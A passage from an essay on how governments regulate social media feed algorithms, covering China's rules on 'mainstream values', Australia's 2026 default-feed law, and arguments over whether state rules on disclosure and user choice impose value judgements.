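Chinese regulators have been explicit about which values a feed should promote. In April 2018 they ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, an app for jokes and short videos, because they considered its content vulgar. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for letting the product depart from "socialist core values" and promised to hire thousands more content reviewers.

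Since 1 March 2022, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies have required companies that use recommendation algorithms to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Companies should display material that fits those values in prominent places, such as the first screen, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows. They may not use algorithms that encourage addiction or excessive spending. A company whose recommender could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it with the regulator within ten working days of launch.

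The values therefore apply to both the filter and the ranker. A company that deleted every forbidden post would still break the rules if its first screen consisted of celebrity gossip. In the weighted sum, the state wants a positive weight for approved material as well as a negative one for harmful material. It doesn't specify the weights, and the authorities determine what "mainstream" means.

The same rules also give users protections that European campaigners would recognise. Companies must explain the basic principles of their recommenders, and users can turn off personalised recommendations or delete the labels a company uses to describe their interests. In a campaign that began in November 2024, the authorities also told platforms to stop enclosing users in "information cocoons" of similar posts. The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but officials can suspend a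 service's updates, and they showed with Neihan Duanzi that they can close a service altogether.

### Australia's choice of default

Australia's government published a draft "digital duty of care" law on 8 September 2026. Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) says that platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed, with or without posts that an algorithm recommends for them personally. The choice applies to people over 16, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government proposes digital duty of care for online services*. Australia already bars younger teenagers from having accounts on major platforms.

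Parliament voted for the plan on 25 November, and the communications minister announced a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Users will be able to set their feed to open with posts from accounts they follow every time they sign in. The law doesn't impose a chronological feed on anyone, though news reports have described the change as a move to chronological defaults.

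Asking people which feed they want could matter more than just letting them switch. Most participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using X's algorithmic default, but in YouGov's poll more Americans preferred chronological feeds. Some of that difference may come from people never changing the setting. Australia will provide a large test of this, especially if platforms have to publish how many people choose each feed.

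Platforms reply that people may say they prefer chronological feeds but use them less. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, answers that less scrolling might be good for users even if it is bad for the companies. Both could be right, and the experiment by Guess and colleagues supports the claim that people use chronological feeds less. But the chronological feeds in that experiment also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, so switching to them could make some feeds worse in other ways.

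### Who chooses the values when the state steps in?

Critics of regulation object that it only moves the choice of values from companies to officials. A user who dislikes a company's choices can leave, at least in principle, but a national rule applies to every platform. China is an extreme case of officials making that choice. The objection has some force in Europe too, because "civic debate" is vague, and a company that fears a fine may demote lawful posts to be safe. In December 2025 the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, accusing him and others of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

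Penalties can impose a value judgement even if the law doesn't state one. Suppose a platform removes a post when the estimated probability that it breaks the rules exceeds W / (W + M), where W is the weight given to a wrongful removal and M the weight given to a missed violation. If the platform treats the two errors as equally bad, at 1 each, the threshold is 50%. If a regulator's fines lead it to raise M to 4, the threshold falls to 20%, and the platform will remove many more innocent posts. The Digital Services Act partly offsets this by requiring platforms to respect free expression and letting users challenge removals and demotions.

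Defenders of regulation reply that the state can require disclosure and user choice without favoring any kind of post. This is a good answer to the charge that every rule about feeds is censorship. The fine against X, for instance, did not depend on the opinions in anyone's feed. Users benefit from knowing how a platform ranks posts and being able to opt out of that ranking, whether they want more tradition or more tolerance.

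Rules that require platforms to disclose how their feeds work and to offer alternatives still involve value judgements by the state. Officials have to decide what companies must disclose. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, because it probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. Officials also decide which alternative feeds a platform must offer. Keeping that list short limits the state's influence, but the choice still matters because a newest-first feed favours people who post constantly, and one based on local popularity favours the majority's taste.

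User choice also protects only the person who chooses. Switching to a chronological feed in January would not have stopped strangers from seeing hostile posts about the councillor in June. To reduce that kind of harm, a legislature or regulator has to decide that preventing it is worth losing some engagement. Unlike a company's choice of weights, such a decision can be debated in public before it takes effect, and voters and courts can reverse it if they are free to do so.
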